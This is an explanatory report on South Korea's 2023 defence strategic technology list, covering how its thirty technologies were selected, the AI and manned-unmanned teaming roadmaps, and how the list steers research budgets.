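# South Korea's list of defence strategic technologies and the place of artificial intelligence in it

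## What the list is and who decides it

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense keeps an official list of defence strategic technologies (국방전략기술) that should get priority in the country's defence research funding. The current list has thirty technologies in ten areas. The first area is artificial intelligence, and the second is manned-unmanned teaming, in which people and crewed vehicles operate together with robots, drones or other uncrewed systems. The ministry published the list in May 2023 in the Basic Plan for Defence Science and Technology Innovation 2023–2037 (*국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037*).

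The list is partly a response to South Korea's slow progress in catching up with American defence technology. Korean assessors put the country at 78% of the American level in 2008 and 79% in 2021, when it ranked ninth in the world. The ministry wants to reach 90% and sixth place by 2037, and hopes that concentrating its research money will help.

The ministry defines a defence strategic technology as one that needs strategic investment and cultivation for the country to meet its defence objectives. It judges that need from the standpoints of national security, leadership on the future battlefield, and links with civilian science. This definition alone excludes very little, but the ministry adds that the term means a set of technologies at a level above individual research projects. "Defence AI platform", for example, is a heading under which officials can place many projects, rather than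 a single project with a budget and an end date.

| Area | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Intelligent battlefield recognition and judgement; intelligent integrated command decision; smart force support; defence AI platform |
| Manned-unmanned teaming | Manned-unmanned cooperation; autonomous mission performance; next-generation warrior platform |
| Quantum | Quantum cryptographic communication; quantum sensors |
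| Space | Space-based surveillance and reconnaissance; ultra-precise satellite navigation; space domain awareness; spacecraft |
| Energy | Directed energy; next-generation power sources |
| Advanced materials | High-performance semiconductors and electronic materials; structural materials for extreme environments; special functional materials |
| Cyber and networks | Hyperconnected networks; cyber warfare response; metaverse training |
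| Sensors and electromagnetic warfare | Next-generation sensors; sensor fusion; electromagnetic warfare response |
| Propulsion | Advanced engines; hypersonic propulsion; underwater propulsion |
| Countering weapons of mass destruction | Missile defence; high-power precision strike; intelligent chemical, biological and radiological defence |

The ministry wanted the list to cover technologies, systems and capabilities, so the entries differ in kind. Quantum sensors are a technology in the ordinary sense, missile defence is a military task, and the warrior platform is a soldier's kit that includes wearable robots and laser small arms.

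South Korea also has a civilian list with nearly the same name, the national strategic technologies (국가전략기술). The science ministry leads that list, which covers fifty technologies in twelve areas, including semiconductors, batteries, hydrogen and artificial intelligence. The defence ministry took that list into account when it chose its own areas, but the two lists belong to different ministries and rest on different laws.

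### The institutions

The Ministry of National Defense writes the Basic Plan and selects the technologies. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys weapons and manages defence research programmes. On its website, DAPA describes its mission as deploying modern weapons rapidly and growing the defence industry on the world market. It also aims to cut the time for a rapid acquisition from twelve years to five by 2027.

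The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) is the state laboratory that develops weapons and military technology, including missiles, naval weapons, drones, command and control, and space systems. The Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement (KRIT) plans, manages and evaluates defence research projects. It opened in 2021 as a subsidiary of the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality. In January 2023, ADD had 3,109 regular posts and KRIT had 372.

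KRIT's researchers did the technical study used to select the technologies on the list. KRIT also helps gather ideas from outside government. In an April 2022 call, *2022년 국방 핵심기술 과제공모* (2022), KRIT and DAPA invited companies, research institutes and universities to propose technologies that future weapons would need. They committed to including the ones they accepted in their medium- and long-term planning documents.

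### The chain of documents

The legal basis for the list is the Defence Science and Technology Innovation Promotion Act of 2020. Under the Act and its own planning rules, the ministry writes a Basic Plan every five years that looks fifteen years ahead. The Act's enforcement decree requires the plan to cover fields of strategic research and development, and the ministry uses the list to meet that requirement. Neither the Act nor the decree defines a defence strategic technology. The last interval was shorter than five years, as the previous policy dates from July 2019 and the ministry confirmed the current plan in April 2023.

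The Basic Plan is guided by two higher-level documents, the defence ministry's Defence Strategy and the science ministry's Science and Technology Basic Plan. The Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee reviews the draft first, under the law that governs weapons buying. The Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology, which deals with science policy across the whole government, reviews it next. The plan is published only after both reviews.

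DAPA then writes two documents each year, an Implementation Plan that puts the Basic Plan into action and a Defence Technology Planning Document. For each technology on the list, these set out a medium- and long-term plan for obtaining it, the research projects that serve it, the timing of development and the route of acquisition. DAPA also checks progress. Je (2024), writing from inside KRIT in *A Study on Regulation and Norms for the Promotion of Research*, describes the same division of labour, in which the ministry selected the thirty technologies and DAPA draws up and carries out a yearly investment plan for them. DAPA's yearly decisions therefore determine much of the practical value of being on the list.

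### The lists of 2014, 2019 and 2023

The current list is the third of its kind. Je traces the practice to the defence science policy for 2014–2028, which used the term "strategic items". The present name was introduced in the policy for 2019–2033.

| Policy | Size | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2028 | 266 items in 8 areas | Command, control and communication; surveillance and reconnaissance; manoeuvre; warships; aircraft; firepower; protection; modelling and simulation |
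| 2019–2033 | 140 technologies in 8 areas | Autonomous and AI-based surveillance and reconnaissance; hyperconnected intelligent command and control; ultra-fast and high-power precision strike; future propulsion and stealth platforms; manned-unmanned combat; individual combat systems; active cyber response and future protection; new cutting-edge technology |
| 2023–2037 | 30 technologies in 10 areas | Artificial intelligence; manned-unmanned teaming; quantum; space; energy; advanced materials; cyber and networks; sensors and electromagnetic warfare; propulsion; countering weapons of mass destruction |

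Planners grouped the technologies differently in 2014, 2019 and 2023. In 2014 they sorted them mostly by type of weapon system, and in 2019 by what the forces wanted to be able to do. By 2023 most of the headings named a technology. None of the 2014 area names mentioned AI, though some of the 266 items may well have involved it. In 2019 AI appeared in an area name as a description of a type of surveillance, and manned-unmanned combat already had its own area. AI did not become a separate area until 2023.

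Critics say the older lists were too broad. Je argues that they covered all the technologies needed for weapons development, and so gave planners no basis for a strategic investment plan. Kim, Gam and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about the 140 technologies in *Research on Defense Strategic Technology of Selection and Concentration*. They grant that this breadth helped bring a wide range of technology into defence, but argue that it made it hard to single out advanced fields and develop them. They note that the leading military powers, by contrast, tend to name around ten priority technologies each.

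Je and Kim's team all work at KRIT, and Kim's team did the study that produced the new list, so they are hardly neutral judges of the old one. Their criticism is still convincing on its face, because a list of 140 priorities gives a planner little help in deciding what comes first. But the drop from 140 entries to 30 exaggerates how much the list narrowed, since some of the drop comes from grouping the same technologies under much broader headings. "Next-generation sensors" alone covers infrared cameras, several kinds of radar, lidar and sonar, and "Advanced engines" covers ground vehicles, ships, aircraft and guided weapons. A better test of the list's narrowness is the share of defence research spending that falls outside all 30 headings.

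### Who chose the ten areas, and when

Documents that DAPA and the ministry published at the time do not support the claim that DAPA chose ten technology areas for the list in 2021.

DAPA was still working with eight areas in March 2021. Grevatt reported in *Seoul launches 2021–35 defence technology plan* that DAPA had launched its Core Technology Plan for 2021–2035, which covered 140 technologies in eight areas, the same numbers as in the 2019 policy. DAPA had broken each technology down further. Autonomous and AI-based surveillance, for instance, included signal processing, which was divided into algorithms, scenario modelling, detection and digital arrays. Ten days after the launch, DAPA invited research proposals in the same eight areas, as Yang reported in *Developing AI Weapon Systems Starting Next Year*. Yang had covered an earlier edition of the plan, for 2020–2034, in July 2020,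 when DAPA was preparing a version that would open more of its contents to companies and universities.

DAPA's September 2021 announcement on future technologies concerned a scheme for skills and jobs. According to Janes, the scheme covered five fields: space, semiconductors, AI, unmanned vehicles and robotics.

Work on the new list began that November, when the ministry formed a task force. Its members came from the defence, science and industry ministries, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services, DAPA, ADD, KRIT and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state think tank. The task force held its first working meeting in February 2022. Between March and May it set the criteria and procedure and picked candidates. Experts from the forces, industry, universities and research institutes reviewed the candidates in June, and their review led to a draft list. In July and August the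 task force took final comments, including some from civilian ministries, and completed the selection.

Officials drafted the Basic Plan between September and December 2022 and took it through the two reviewing bodies between January and March 2023. The ministry confirmed it in April and published it in May, with a foreword by the minister, Lee Jong-sup.

The ministry says it took the twelve areas of the civilian list into account when it chose its ten, but the science ministry selected those twelve in October 2022, two months after the defence selection was supposedly finished. Officials may have regrouped the thirty technologies late in the year, or they may have worked from an earlier version of the civilian list. The science ministry sat on the task force from the start, and Kim and colleagues date a government strategy on such technologies to 2021. Neither explanation implies that the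 ten areas were chosen as early as 2021.

While the task force worked, officials continued to use lists of eight technologies, though the lists differed. The ministry's work report of December 2021 has "eight core technologies", among them unmanned systems, sensing, special materials and energy weapons, and no list of ten. In March 2022, Park (2022), in *S. Korea to accelerate development of hypersonic aerial vehicle and quantum radar*, reported that DAPA would spend 266.4 billion won that year on eight types of military technology. That sum matches the 2022 budget of the future-challenge programme, which funds ambitious research for which the military has not yet stated a requirement. The eight types are therefore almost certainly the programme's eight "game changers": AI, unmanned autonomy, space, energy, hypersonics, future communications and cybersecurity, synthetic biology, and quantum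 technology. The label was still in use in November 2022, as Yang (2022) shows in *K-Defense Industry to Capture 5% of Global Market by 2027*. The ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* had given another list, which included the Internet of Things and 3D printing. With so many overlapping lists, someone could easily attribute the wrong number to the wrong agency.

The ministry chose the technologies, but DAPA also influenced the result. It sat on the task force, and its specialists were among the experts who scored the candidates. KRIT's influence was probably greater, since Kim and colleagues worked out the candidates and designed the scoring before ministries and agencies negotiated the final selection.

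The only trace of a DAPA list of ten is a footnote in the Basic Plan. It credits the ministry's estimates of how many researchers South Korea has in various fields to a DAPA strategy for developing and industrialising "ten innovative technology areas" (10대 혁신기술 분야별 개발 및 산업화 추진전략). The footnote has no date, and the strategy's date, its contents and any connection with the claim about 2021 have not been established. The ten areas are also uncertain, because the ministry's table has eleven rows: space, hypersonics, advanced aircraft engines, unmanned and autonomous systems, AI, cyber, quantum, synthetic biology, energy, semiconductors and sensors, and marine technology. If those rows even roughly follow DAPA's scheme, DAPA's ten areas differed from the ministry's. The table includes synthetic biology and marine technology, which are not separate areas on the 2023 list, and omits advanced materials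 and the countering of weapons of mass destruction, which are.

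## How the technologies were chosen and what the list says about AI

For their technical study, Kim and colleagues collected about 3,000 technologies, which expert panels reduced to 111 candidates. Specialists scored the candidates, and government agencies then negotiated the final list of thirty.

### From 3,000 technologies to 111 candidates

The team drew twenty keywords from defence planning documents, the armed services' ideas about future war, long-term weapons plans and other countries' priority lists. Many were fields of technology, such as AI, quantum, semiconductors and synthetic biology, but "warrior" and "platform" were also keywords. The team then used the keywords to group the 3,000 technologies it had taken from the 2019 list, existing defence research projects, the priorities of civilian ministries, forecasts of emerging technology and foreign lists.

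A portfolio for each keyword covered the scope of the field, its component technologies, research at home and abroad, the capabilities the forces would want and the development goals. Panels from companies, universities and research institutes discussed the portfolios and settled on the 111 candidates. The largest cut, from 3,000 to 111, was therefore made through discussion, before anything had been scored.

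According to the ministry's Basic Plan, defence planners also reviewed the services' concepts and long-term weapons plans and identified five fields where the forces would need better technology: unmanned (intelligent) systems, space, networks, robots and supersonic flight. Intelligence appears there only in brackets, as a quality of unmanned systems. AI probably has a separate place on the final list more because of foreign lists and the government's policy of building an "AI science and technology" military than because of this analysis of weapons needs.

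### Scoring the candidates

Defence agencies agreed on four criteria for choosing the technologies. Strategic importance is a technology's value to defence policy and its wider effect on society and the economy. Urgency depends on how soon the country needs the research, given international disputes over technology and South Korea's own weapons needs. Feasibility is the chance of obtaining the technology if the defence sector concentrates its effort on it. Innovativeness is how difficult and ambitious the work is.

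KRIT weighted the criteria using the analytic hierarchy process, which converts pairwise comparisons into numerical weights. An expert compares the four criteria two at a time, making six pairs, and judges which one in each pair matters more and by how much. The answers fill a table in which entry *a*ᵢⱼ is how many times as important criterion *i* is as criterion *j*, and entry *a*ⱼᵢ is 1/*a*ᵢⱼ. If the expert is perfectly consistent, every entry equals *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ, the ratio of the two criteria's weights, so the weights can be calculated directly from the table.

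Real answers are rarely fully consistent. Someone may rate A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, but A only four times as important as C, when consistency would require six. The method therefore calculates the weights that best fit the whole table, usually by finding its principal eigenvector, and measures how inconsistent the answers are. KRIT surveyed defence experts with this method and discarded the most inconsistent replies. The resulting weights were 0.32 for strategic importance, 0.28 for urgency, 0.21 for feasibility and 0.19 for innovativeness.

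Specialists then assessed the 111 candidates in writing. Each candidate received a score from 1 to 5 on eleven indicators:

- **Policy:** usefulness to defence, influence on the future battlefield, and relevance to key forces and to other countries' strategies.
- **Economy:** wider economic effects, scope for using civilian technology, and ease of acquisition.
- **Technology:** current level, gap with the leaders, difficulty, scope for extension to other uses, and stage of development.

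KRIT linked the indicators to the four criteria and multiplied the results by the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology scored 4 for strategic importance, 5 for urgency, 2 for feasibility and 3 for innovativeness. Its total would be:

(0.32 × 4) + (0.28 × 5) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.19 × 3) = 1.28 + 1.40 + 0.42 + 0.57 = **3.67**

An unweighted average of the four scores would be 3.5, so the weights raise this technology's total slightly. If it were easy to obtain but not urgent, with the 5 and the 2 swapped, the total would fall to 3.46. This example leaves out the certainty term in the paper's formula, which presumably measures how sure the specialists were.

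The four criteria overlap more than is apparent from their weights, because five of the eleven indicators count towards two criteria each. Ease of acquisition, for instance, counts towards both feasibility and urgency, and the gap with the leading countries counts towards both urgency and innovativeness. Kim and colleagues warn that numerical methods can produce biased results if the indicators are badly designed, which is one reason they combined the scores with expert discussion.

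KRIT passed the ranking to the relevant ministries and agencies, with a breakdown by the main indicators. After negotiation, they settled on the thirty technologies in ten areas. They considered both the links with the civilian list and how well the choices matched the twenty keywords.

KRIT has not published the candidates' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the final thirty scored highest, or whether AI did better than, say, sensors. Synthetic biology, for example, was one of KRIT's twenty keywords and one of the "game changers" in the future-challenge programme, but it has no entry on the final list. It may have scored poorly, or scored well and been dropped in the negotiations.

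### Artificial intelligence

The ministry says it included the AI area mainly to improve decisions in battle and to cope with a shrinking supply of conscripts. The area has four technologies.

Intelligent battlefield recognition and judgement combines data from many kinds of sensors to find, identify and track targets and to assess the situation. Intelligent integrated command decision uses that assessment to propose the best course of action to a commander. Smart force support covers work behind the front, such as predicting which supplies a unit will need, spotting equipment that is about to fail, and managing transport, staff and medical care. The defence AI platform provides the algorithms, data and computing power for developing and running military AI.

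The ministry also drew up a three-period roadmap for each area. The table gives the main steps for AI and for manned-unmanned teaming.

| | Up to 5 years | 5 to 15 years | Beyond 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: main goal** | Intelligent detection | AI-based analysis of many kinds of data | AI-based support for command decisions |
| Tracking and awareness | One object in real time | Several objects in real time | Real-time awareness of concealed areas |
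| Understanding the battlefield | Fixed rules | Machine learning | Explainable real-time forecasting |
| Groups of machines | Assigning tasks to small groups | Planning and assigning missions for large groups | Real-time planning for groups of mixed types |
| Command | Human analysts and commanders | AI help with warning signs and courses of action | An AI intelligence and operations staff officer |
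| **Teaming: main goal** | Assistance and support missions | Joint manned-unmanned missions | Autonomous missions by unmanned systems |
| Operator's role | Involved in the mission | Supervises the mission | No operator |
| Route planning | Two- and three-dimensional routes | Routes based on the machine's own exploration | Routes planned by AI |
| Response to faults | Based on prior information | Based on data | Based on learning |
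| Remote control | Voice | Gestures and movement | Brain and body signals |

The AI roadmap moves from perceiving the battlefield to analysing it and then to advising a commander. Soo-Gwan Kim, another KRIT researcher, explains in *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies for defense* (2023) that the ministry had announced a similar sequence in July 2022, with stages for recognition, judgement and decision. Even in the roadmap's last period, the ministry's goal is for AI to support a commander rather than take command, though an AI staff officer would have great influence over the commander's choice.

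The periods make more sense as estimates of when a capability will mature than as starting dates for research. For example, tracking several targets at once belongs to the second period, but Soo-Gwan Kim lists work on it among the projects already under way in 2023. If the periods run from the plan's publication, the last one begins in about 2038, by which time the plan will have ended and the ministry will have rewritten it several times.

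Much of the detail behind the four headings is in other documents. Majumdar's *South Korea outlines AI plans for defence* describes a separate KRIT road map for AI, with 272 core technologies for thirty military systems, including command and control, ground sensors and cybersecurity. Those thirty systems are unrelated to the thirty technologies on the ministry's list.

The defence AI platform is the vaguest of the four headings. Soo-Gwan Kim objects that it lumps together algorithms, datasets, software, computing resources and networks, which makes it hard to see what officials are funding. Kim counted 108 AI projects under way or planned, 46 of them under the platform. Kim proposes moving data processing, wireless communication and network security to a separate heading, which would leave 25 projects under the platform and show how few deal with security. The objection is fair, because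 a heading that covers over two-fifths of the AI projects does little to set priorities among them.

The ministry counts good communications infrastructure and a growing civilian AI industry as strengths in the area. The weaknesses it lists are a shortage of original technology and specialists, and strict security rules. It sees opportunities in government support and in cooperation with the United States, but worries that other countries are building closed AI ecosystems and that global technology companies are buying up promising firms.

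In the KRIT survey that Soo-Gwan Kim cites, experts put South Korean defence AI at 77.9% of the level of the leading country, the United States, and 4.1 years behind it. They put civilian AI at 81.7% and 2.4 years behind. The ministry's chart in the Basic Plan makes the two look almost equal, with 51.2% for civilian AI and 48.8% for defence. Those percentages match each survey score's share of the two scores' total, and they do not reflect the 1.7-year gap between civilian and defence AI.

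The size of the staff shortage depends on who is counted. The ministry estimates that about 16,100 people work on AI in public research institutes and industry. Soo-Gwan Kim also cites a 2019 newspaper figure of only 2,664 true specialists, about 9% of the American total. Kim argues that security rules for the closed defence network prevent the military from building large datasets, and that even a commercial security product can take more than three months to clear. The ministry's plans for reforming these rules ran until 2027, which Kim considered too slow.

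### Manned-unmanned teaming

The second area has three technologies. Manned-unmanned cooperation covers the planning, division of tasks, control systems and interfaces that let people and machines carry out a mission together. It also covers cooperation among different types of unmanned systems. With autonomous mission performance, a robot would use live information about the battlefield, its equipment, its battery and any faults to plan a route, carry out the mission and reassign tasks on its own when conditions change. The next-generation warrior platform is the soldier's kit, which also includes aids to awareness and decision-making.

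Saving labour is a large part of the area's appeal. The ministry wants to reduce casualties and the number of people needed to run equipment, and it also hopes for unmanned logistics and automated factories. GovConExec's *South Korea Counts AI, Autonomous Systems as Top Defense Technology Priorities* reports that Seong Tae Jeong, an official at ADD, made the same case at a conference in Honolulu, saying that "territorial defense can no longer rely solely on human resources".

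The roadmap's most consequential line reduces the operator's role over three periods. In the first, a person takes part in the machine's mission, in the second a person supervises it, and in the third the machine carries it out with no operator. This goes further than the AI roadmap, in which a commander still receives advice at the end. The two are compatible, since a human commander could order a mission that a machine then carries out alone, but the commander would be much further from the individual decisions.

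The entry for the third period is only a few words long and does not separate carrying supplies from scouting or firing weapons. It does not establish that machines will be allowed to choose human targets, or that a person must approve every attack. The shortage of soldiers gives planners a reason to reduce human supervision, since a machine that needs a full-time supervisor frees up fewer people than one that does not.

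In the area of countering weapons of mass destruction, the ministry similarly plans to move from AI-based engagement control, which helps direct weapons against incoming threats, to autonomous engagement control. Missile defence leaves people very little time to react, so the case for automation is stronger than in most other kinds of combat. Some of the most sensitive uses of AI on the list are therefore outside the area called "artificial intelligence".

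Manned-unmanned teaming is the second area on the priority list, but the ministry says South Korea lacks important components for it, such as sensors and actuators (the parts that make a robot move), as well as software. It says the country also lacks a systematic strategy for developing unmanned technology and directing investment in it. In the area's favour, the ministry cites government policy, the military's desire for such systems, and the commercial spread of self-driving cars and urban air vehicles. It lists as threats foreign companies' head start in the market and a widening gap as richer competitors invest.

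### Comparison with the civilian list

The science ministry also relied partly on expert assessment when it chose the civilian list, according to the Korea-EU Research Centre (K-ERC). Officials began with ten critical technologies chosen the year before and carried out a further survey. Science policy experts led the evaluation, and a second panel of diplomacy and security experts examined the process.

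The defence ministry printed the AI entries from both lists side by side in the Basic Plan:

| Civilian list, 2022 | Defence list, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Efficient learning and better AI infrastructure | Intelligent battlefield recognition and judgement |
| Advanced AI modelling and decision-making | Intelligent integrated command decision |
| Safe and trustworthy AI | Smart force support |
| AI for industrial use and innovation | Defence AI platform |

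Some entries have clear counterparts, although the rows are not matching pairs. Infrastructure corresponds roughly to the defence AI platform, and decision-making to command decision support. "Safe and trustworthy AI" has no counterpart on the defence list. The civilian list may have changed since, because the science ministry planned to revise it in September 2025, according to Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025).

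The defence plan includes explainable AI, meaning AI whose users can see why it reached a result. The ministry lists it among the requirements for AI-assisted command, but places explainable battlefield forecasting in the last period, beyond fifteen years. AI help with courses of action is planned for the second period, so commanders could receive machine-generated proposals years before the ministry expects the system to explain its forecasts well. Soo-Gwan Kim found that only one of the 108 projects, with about 1% of their total planned cost, is on explainable battlefield AI, though others may include some work on explanation.

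Explanation is only one part of safety. A commander may understand why a system mistook a lorry for a missile launcher, but that doesn't prevent the mistake. Safe military AI also has to cope with unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception, and to fail in ways that people can notice and correct.

The ministry knew of broader approaches abroad. Its survey of other countries' priorities in the Basic Plan includes "trusted AI and autonomy" from the American defence department's list of fourteen technologies and "trusted autonomous systems" from an Australian list. The ministry may have left trustworthiness off its own list simply because it prefers headings that describe military uses. Smart force support and command decision support are uses of AI, whereas trustworthiness is a quality that every military AI system ought to have. The ministry may also expect to draw on civilian research,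 since it tells officials to check for usable civilian results before they start a defence project.

Both explanations have some merit, but a missing heading can still affect what gets funded. Officials decide whether a project belongs to a defence strategic technology from the technology's definition, expected development and goals. Researchers who want to study how a targeting system fails would have to present the work as part of battlefield recognition or the AI platform. Civilian research will not answer all their questions, because the military is gathering its own data on threats and combat.

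Outside the list, the Basic Plan calls for separate development and testing procedures for AI. The ministry wants developers to work in repeated cycles and the rules to allow a system's performance to change as it learns. It expects most of the changes to be improvements. Testers would need a way to detect those that are not, since a system that passed its tests could perform worse after further learning.

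## How the list steers budgets and research projects

The list has no budget of its own. Officials fund its technologies through the projects they choose for existing research programmes. The ministry tracks this spending in three of those programmes: core technology, future-challenge and civil-military.

### The three programmes

The core technology programme is the largest. It funds technology for weapons that the military has decided to acquire or will probably request, especially technology that other countries have but refuse to share. Kim, Park and Jang (2025) describe how it works in *An Analysis of Budget Execution Status and Characteristics by Project Type*. Universities and government institutes do most of the basic research. Planners time the later stages, applied research and test development, so that the technology is ready when development of the weapon begins. In a "weapon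 package", planners work out in advance which technologies a weapon will need, and a consortium develops them together. The state pays the full cost of projects led by companies, universities and government institutes.

The future-challenge programme, which ADD runs, starts from the technology instead, in the hope that the results will create demand for weapons nobody has yet requested.

The civil-military programme pays for research with both civilian and military uses, and DAPA shares the work with civilian ministries. The programme's 2025 plan concentrated on AI, semiconductors and robotics, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Implementation Plan for Civil-Military Technology Cooperation Project Finalized*.

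The ministry has suggested using basic research and international cooperation for technology that needs long-term investment. The core technology and future-challenge programmes would cover technology that South Korea must be able to make for itself fairly soon, and the civil-military programme would cover fields where the country needs to keep a clear lead.

### From proposal to funding

A core technology project usually begins with a military plan. Every five years the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe how the forces expect to fight in future. They compare the capabilities this would require with those the forces have, and the armed services then request weapons to fill the gaps. Kim and Jeong (2024) explain in *A Study on the Improving Plan of Defense Technology Planning* that KRIT then combines the resulting weapons plan with DAPA's yearly Implementation Plan to produce the Defence Technology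 Planning Document, and that the projects in that document receive funding.

The document uses the list at this stage by matching projects to development goals for each listed technology. Some goals have no matching project, which Kim and Jeong interpret as an invitation for the forces, companies and researchers to propose one. A DAPA working committee approves core technology projects, and another committee approves future-challenge projects. The committee that approved a project must also approve any changes to it. Je considers this too slow for technology that quickly becomes outdated and proposes letting working-level officials approve changes.

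DAPA's 2021 call for core technology proposals shows the timetable. DAPA asked for applied research, test development or international joint research in the eight areas of the 2019 list. Proposals were due by 31 May, military and civilian experts assessed them, and DAPA planned to decide in October and start work the next year. Yang reported a core technology budget of 445.6 billion won for 2021, up about 34% on the year before. (The ministry later gave 631.8 billion won for the same year, so the two figures probably cover different sets of projects.)

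KRIT's *2025년 국방핵심기술 과제공모 안내* (2025) announced a narrower call, open from 1 May to 30 June, for basic research and international joint research only. On DAPA's instructions, KRIT did not invite applied research or test development. Outsiders therefore could not use the call to propose the national projects closest to a finished weapon, though officials can also plan such projects themselves. KRIT divided the call by type of research, not by area of technology as DAPA had in 2021.

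Researchers do not always follow the priorities named in a call for proposals. In the 2022 round, planners advertised 108 technologies and received 418 proposals, but 293 of these (70%) had little to do with the advertised technologies, according to an analysis that Kim and Jeong cite. The round took place before the ministry had finished the current list, but a list with broader headings would not necessarily produce better-aimed proposals and might only make more of them appear to fit.

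The future-challenge programme uses the list when gathering ideas for research topics, before it calls for bids. The Agency for Defense Development's *'25년도 미래도전국방기술 연구개발사업 수요조사* (2024) asked institutions in March 2024 to suggest research for the following year in the ten areas of defence strategic technology. The agency uses such surveys to plan topics jointly with researchers, then invites bids only on the topics it has chosen. One topic in its *미래도전국방기술 연구개발사업 '26년 산학연 주관 개별과제 제안서 공모* (2026) was highly reflective mirrors for megawatt-class lasers, which belongs under "directed energy" on the list.

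### Spending in 2022

For its 2022 baseline, the ministry counted about 300 projects on the listed technologies in the three programmes. Together they had about 600 billion won, a sum calculated in the table from the programme budgets and the ministry's percentages.

| Programme | 2022 budget (billion won) | Share spent on the list | Amount (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technology | 766.8 | 26% | 199 |
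| Future-challenge | 266.4 | 99% | 264 |
| Civil-military | 159.0 | 92% | 146 |
| **Total** | **1,192.2** | **51%** | **609** |

Almost half the money in the three programmes therefore went to technology outside all thirty headings. By that measure, the list is narrower than its headings suggest. But the 609 billion won is only about 12% of the 4.9 trillion won South Korea spent on defence research and development in 2022. Most of the rest went to developing particular weapons, making imported parts domestically and running the state institutes, and the ministry did not classify that spending by the list.

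The 2022 figures do not measure the list's influence, because officials had set that year's budgets before the task force finished choosing the technologies. The future-challenge programme reached 99% because its eight "game changers" already nearly matched the ministry's new areas. The core technology programme had by far the lowest share, although Je notes that it is the only one whose guidelines tell officials to consider the list when they plan and manage projects.

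Manned-unmanned teaming received the most money of the ten areas, with 11.0%, and came first in all three programmes. Space followed with 6.6%, cyber and networks with 6.1%, propulsion with 5.4%, and sensors and electromagnetic warfare with 5.0%. These must be shares of the three programmes' whole budget rather than of the money spent on the list, because they add up to about 34% and the other five areas, with no more than 5.0% each, could not make up the rest.

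AI was among those five, so it received less than about 60 billion won from the three programmes, although it heads the list. The Ministry of National Defense named AI and space as the two areas that most needed more money. It also wanted to concentrate investment on manned-unmanned teaming and on countering weapons of mass destruction.

### Rules and targets

The ministry's main rule is that at least half the money for core technology projects should go to technologies on the list. For the future-challenge programme, it wants to keep the share at 95% or more. DAPA is to set priorities among the areas each year in the Implementation Plan, after consulting the other bodies involved, and to revise them as needed.

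Raising the list's share of the core technology programme's budget from 26% to 50% would be a large change. The budget rose to 1.04 trillion won in 2023, so half of it would be 520 billion, more than two and a half times the amount spent on the list in 2022. How much the research itself would change depends on how strictly officials classify projects. In a 2023 study, Soo-Gwan Kim sorted all 837 of the programme's current and planned projects into the list's ten areas. Kim counted projects in a long-term plan, while the ministry counted one year's funding, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, if every project can be placed on the list, officials could reach 50% largely by relabelling projects.

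It is also unclear how binding the rule is. Kim and Jeong describe the 50% and 95% shares as part of the current system, but they cite only the ministry's plan. In June 2024, Je was still proposing that DAPA write a budget quota for the list into the programme rules. The shares are therefore better understood as policy targets than legal requirements.

The ministry set two further targets:

- **AI research:** from about 2% of defence research and development to 5% in 2025 and 10% in 2030.
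- **All defence research and development:** from 9.04% of the defence budget in 2023 to about 10% in 2027.

The first target required AI's share to grow two and a half times in about two years and then to double in five. The 2% starting point probably includes AI work outside the list's AI area, since the three programmes spent at most slightly more than 1% of all defence research funding on that area in 2022. Officials could therefore move towards the target by funding AI in missiles or sensors, without spending more on the area called "artificial intelligence".

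The ministry planned little growth in the two programmes that would do most of this work. It aimed to spend about 7.3 trillion won on core technology and future-challenge research between 2023 and 2027, an average of 1.46 trillion a year. That is only about 5% more than the two programmes received in 2023. Much of any increase for AI would have to come from funding for other technologies or from other parts of the research budget.

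There is little evidence of what the ministry has achieved. Je wrote in 2024 that investment in the listed technologies was going smoothly, but gave no spending shares. MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025) reported that the ministry's 2026 budget proposal would raise funding for projects labelled as AI by more than 20%. That is roughly the yearly growth needed to raise AI's share of research spending from 5% to 10% by 2030, if total research spending grows by about 5% a year. But the ministry did not publish a full breakdown of its AI activities, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI's share had reached 5% in 2025. Projects labelled as AI may include purchases as well as research.

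The target for all defence research is rising because the defence budget is growing. The Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years* puts the 2026 budget at 65.9 trillion won, up 7.5% on 2025. A tenth of that would be 6.6 trillion won, compared with the 5.15 trillion won spent on research and development in 2023.

Researchers may be slow to spend the money budgeted for them. Kim, Park and Jang examined 224 core technology projects from December 2021 to April 2025, excluding those led by designated defence firms. The projects had spent 55% of their combined budget of 590 billion won. Many were probably still running, which would partly explain the low total, but the yearly figures also show a slow start. Applied research and test development projects spent on average only 27.5% of their first year's budget, compared with 71.2% in the second year. A sudden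 increase in AI funding would probably take a year or more to turn into research.

Digital Today's *Government steps up push to foster next national strategic technologies* reports that the government plans focused investment in defence strategic technologies, including AI, unmanned systems and defence semiconductors. But projects in these priority areas can still be cut. According to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026), the government's proposed 2027 budget included only 3% of the money requested for a domestic unmanned ground vehicle, while an overseas purchase of loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) kept nearly all of its funding. The rules on research shares do not cover the vehicle project because it is a purchase rather than research. The cut still matters for research, because companies have less reason to develop unmanned systems if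 the military may not buy them.

### Why AI research fits the core technology programme badly

The core technology programme prepares technology for use in weapons. Missile defence fits the programme well because the military already plans to buy interceptors and radars, so a researcher working on a better seeker can name the weapon that will use it. The ministry acknowledged this when it set the 50% rule, telling officials to meet it mainly with technologies tied to weapons requirements, such as those for countering weapons of mass destruction.

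A method for training AI on scarce data is harder to assign to a project because it might help with drones, satellite images and maintenance, but no single weapon depends on it. Kim and Jeong point out that most military systems could share AI, big data and cloud computing, while South Korea organises research separately for each system. Several teams may therefore pay to solve the same problem, while a shared project to solve it may have no sponsor.

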